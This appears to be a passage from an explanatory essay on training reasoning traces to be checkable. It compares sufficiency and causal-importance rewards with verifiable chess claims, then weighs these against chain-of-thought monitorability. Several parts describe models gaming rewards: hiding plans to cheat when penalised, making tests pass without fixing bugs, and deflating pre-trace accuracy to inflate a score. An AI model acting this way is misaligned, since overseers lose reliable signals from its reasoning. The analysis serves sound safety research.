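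"Faithful" here means only that the translation keeps the solver's final answer. A translator that replaced the false rule in line 7 with the correct one would count as faithful, because the solution would still end in 33. When the answer is wrong, the translation must contain some flaw, since no sound argument ends in 37, but that flaw may differ from the solver's. For example, the solver might have counted multiples of 24, while the translation lists multiples of 12 and leaves out four of them. A checker that notices the missing numbers correctly rejects the answer, but a developer trying to fix the solver would look for the wrong mistake. Anyone who wants to judge the solver's argument therefore still needs a planted-error audit.

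### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu and colleagues used a single model. They measured whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone (sufficiency) and how much cutting the trace short changes the model's answer (causal importance).

To measure it, they keep only the first k tokens of a trace, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives its original answer. With T tokens in the full trace,

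causal importance = the average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over k = 1, 2, ..., T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model gives the answer 33 a probability of 0.95 after reading the whole small trace. If the probability would have been 0.05 after an early cut, that cut contributes 0.71 to the average. If it would have been 0.90 from the start, each cut contributes less than 0.01, and the trace made almost no difference. These contributions are direct evidence of whether the model relied on its written argument, which rewriting the trace cannot show. They could also help locate the steps that matter. A jump in the probability of 33 just after line 7 would suggest that the model used something in that line, although it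 might be the number 12 rather than the false rule.

Answer-only training of Qwen2.5-3B lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 17 for sufficiency. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote anything. In an extreme case, another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle and ended up writing traces that read "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

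Answer-only training doesn't always make traces worse. Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. This fits the earlier finding that traces deteriorated on tasks the model could learn without them. A developer can test whether a task is of this kind by training a copy of the model to answer directly.

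### Restoring the trace with examples or rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks, including small sudokus and matrix manipulation, on which both measures had fallen to almost zero. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote worked solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it for correct answers as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

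| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets, so the clearer traces came with higher accuracy rather than a legibility tax. But the examples also taught the model how to solve the tasks, so the gain isn't evidence that clarity itself improves accuracy. Only a few examples were needed to stop sufficiency from collapsing, perhaps because models that start with clear traces tend to keep them.

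The other remedy requires no examples and instead adds the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either score generally improved both measures without lowering final accuracy, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. Three additional runs with the causal importance reward gave similar final accuracy, but the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the sufficiency runs, which need many calls to a commercial model. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

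A reward for causal importance could also make the model worse at answering without a trace. The score compares the model's answers before and after it writes the trace, so the model can raise the score by doing worse beforehand. The accuracy figures can't rule out this decline because they measure answers given after the whole trace. Testing the trained model on direct answers would show whether it had happened.

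### Why a sufficient trace can still be wrong

Yu and colleagues describe sufficiency as a permissive measure because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. One of their examples shows how a false argument can also pass. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5.

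After training for correct answers, the model described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The answer is right, but the shape is wrong, and two of the three corners lie outside the region. If we delete the 4.5, a reader can still work it out from the multiplication, so the trace would probably count as sufficient. It would also earn full reward for its answer. The paper correctly presents it as an example of traces becoming clearer and more detailed, but the added detail makes a false argument look more convincing.

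The researchers were more worried that a model might pass by repeating the question in its trace. They therefore built a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question before the reader sees the trace. The gains from the joint reward persisted, so copying the question doesn't explain them. But removing the question doesn't make the reader check the argument, and the prompt tells the reader to follow the trace without deviation.

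Their formula has another loophole. The reader may reply "no answer found". If it replies this way both with and without the question, the formula, taken literally, gives a full score because the two replies agree. An implementation should count such cases as failures.

Low sufficiency is still a useful warning that a trace is too vague to check. To discourage false arguments, a reward must depend on whether the individual claims are true.

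### Rewarding claims that a program can check

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, propose such a reward, which they call verifiable process supervision. Their main test is chess, where a program can check statements about a position. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on traces that follow a fixed template, so that each kind of claim always appears in a predictable place.
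2. During reinforcement learning, have a program extract the claims and compare them with the rules of chess and the analysis of a strong chess engine.
3. Reward the model for choosing a good move and for making accurate claims.

The template covers three candidate moves. For each one, the model states whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how the game is likely to continue, and who is better and by how much. It also estimates the player's chance of winning. It ends by naming the best move. The researchers generated 10,000 such traces from a database of analysed positions.

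The reward is

R = F + A + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + w_K r_K)

F is the reward for the right format, and A is the reward for the quality of the move. Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of claim, the weights w add up to 1, and λ sets how much the claims count. A claim such as "this captures a pawn" is scored as right or wrong, while a numerical estimate gets full credit if it is close enough and less the further off it is.

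The weights change during training to favor the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong. If μ is the running average score for one kind of claim, its weight is proportional to

exp((1 − μ) / T)

where T controls how strongly the weights favor weak areas. Suppose there are only two kinds of claim, with average scores of 0.9 for captures and 0.4 for winning chances. With T = 0.5, their weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. A minimum weight keeps the easier claims from being neglected. Compared with fixed weights, this made little difference to models that had seen 10,000 example positions. For models that had seen a million, it cut the average error in the estimated winning chances from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points.

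The table compares the full method with the template alone and with the template followed by answer-only training. "Consistent" is the share of positions in which the model recommends the move with the best winning chances according to its own trace.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Template only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
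| Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Answer only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Answer and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Answer-only training more than doubled the share of best moves but badly damaged the analysis. The second model contradicted its own figures in over two thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this without lowering accuracy. The template doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy either, since models trained for correct answers without it peaked at 50.7% and 53.9%.

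Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on grade-school word problems with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy was 76.0% with answer-only training after the template and 76.3% with the full method. Compared with answer-only training, the full method raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the trace's own conclusion from 62.1% to 88.9%. Because the answer-only model got 76.0% of the problems right but only 62.1% of its answers matched their traces, at least 13.9% of its answers were correct but didn't match, which would have given a checker reading those traces good reason to reject them.

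These are the best results in this section because they include direct measurements of whether the claims are true. But the chess traces are still far from reliable. An average error of 22 or 29 points is large on a scale of 0 to 100, and the predicted continuations matched the engine's for only 37.6% and 36.2% of moves. Consistency also doesn't show that a trace influenced the choice of move, because a model could choose its move first and then assign it the highest number. Measuring causal importance on these models would help show whether they use their analysis.

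The arithmetic reward wouldn't catch either error in the small trace, because all the equations in the trace are true. To catch the false rule, the template would have to make the model write out the rule behind each calculation, as a careful translation into Lean would. Someone would then have to anticipate every kind of rule a model might use.

The method's main limit is that it needs a program that can determine whether each intermediate claim is true, as a chess engine nearly can. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores a model's intermediate actions using programs that solve the task. It has the same limit and leaves open-ended environments as an unsolved challenge. Where no such program exists, developers can use a learned process reward model, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased and that the solver may learn to exploit their mistakes.

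### The case against rewarding the trace

The joint reward and verifiable process supervision both train the model's reasoning. Some developers want to leave this reasoning untrained because they read it for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a task. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalized models for thoughts about cheating. The penalty didn't stop most of the cheating, and it led models to hide their intentions.

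Suppose a coding model writes "I'll make the tests pass without fixing the bug" and then does so. If a grader reads the trace and lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving out the sentence is often easier, and a grader that relies on the trace can't tell which the model did, so a trace that reveals less can score better.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the ability to monitor models through their traces may be fragile, and urges developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated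 graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Taken literally, this guideline would rule out both methods, since a model or a program has to read the trace to compute the reward.

It isn't clear that the evidence supports so broad a rule. OpenAI penalised models for expressing particular intentions, which creates an incentive to conceal them. Rewarding accurate claims about a chess position creates no such incentive. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, rewarding sufficiency also tended to make the answers depend more on the trace, so the text became more relevant as well as clearer. However, their puzzles gave the models little to hide, and the models were far weaker than the ones OpenAI is worried about.

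A fixed template could make the model harder to monitor while making its argument easier to check, even if training never penalises honest remarks. The template leaves no place for a correction like the small trace's "Wait, 12 isn't on that list", or for a plan to cheat, but the model may still make either one without writing it down.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same text to check whether an argument is sound and to monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A trace that openly describes a plan to cheat is useful for monitoring even if it is messy, while a tidy proof written after the fact may be useful only for checking the argument. Someone who rewards the trace should therefore measure both checkability and monitorability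 before and after training, rather than rely on clarity scores alone.

### What a separate translator leaves unsolved

Using a separate translator avoids the dispute. The solver gets no reward for making its trace look clear or harmless, the translator writes the version for the checker, and a monitor can still read the original. OpenAI similarly suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up traces before showing them to users. This separation works only if the translator's scores never become part of the solver's reward. Later training the solver to produce solutions that translate well would indirectly put the same pressure on its trace again.

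A trace that is left alone can still become less informative. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, traces deteriorated on many tasks when models were rewarded only for correct answers. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer systems can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps. The researchers attribute this partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save compute. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but it needs more compute. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

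If the solver's trace omits the real reasons for an answer, the translator can't recover them. It can still write a sound argument of its own, which may be enough for someone checking a theorem. But that argument isn't evidence of how the solver reached its answer, and a polished translation could make readers overconfident that they understand the solver.

A frozen solver also keeps making the same errors. If it uses the false rule from line 7, it will still answer 31 when the question is about 4 and 8, and the translator will have to produce a justification for that answer. The checker may catch the mistake, but preventing it would require training the solver further.
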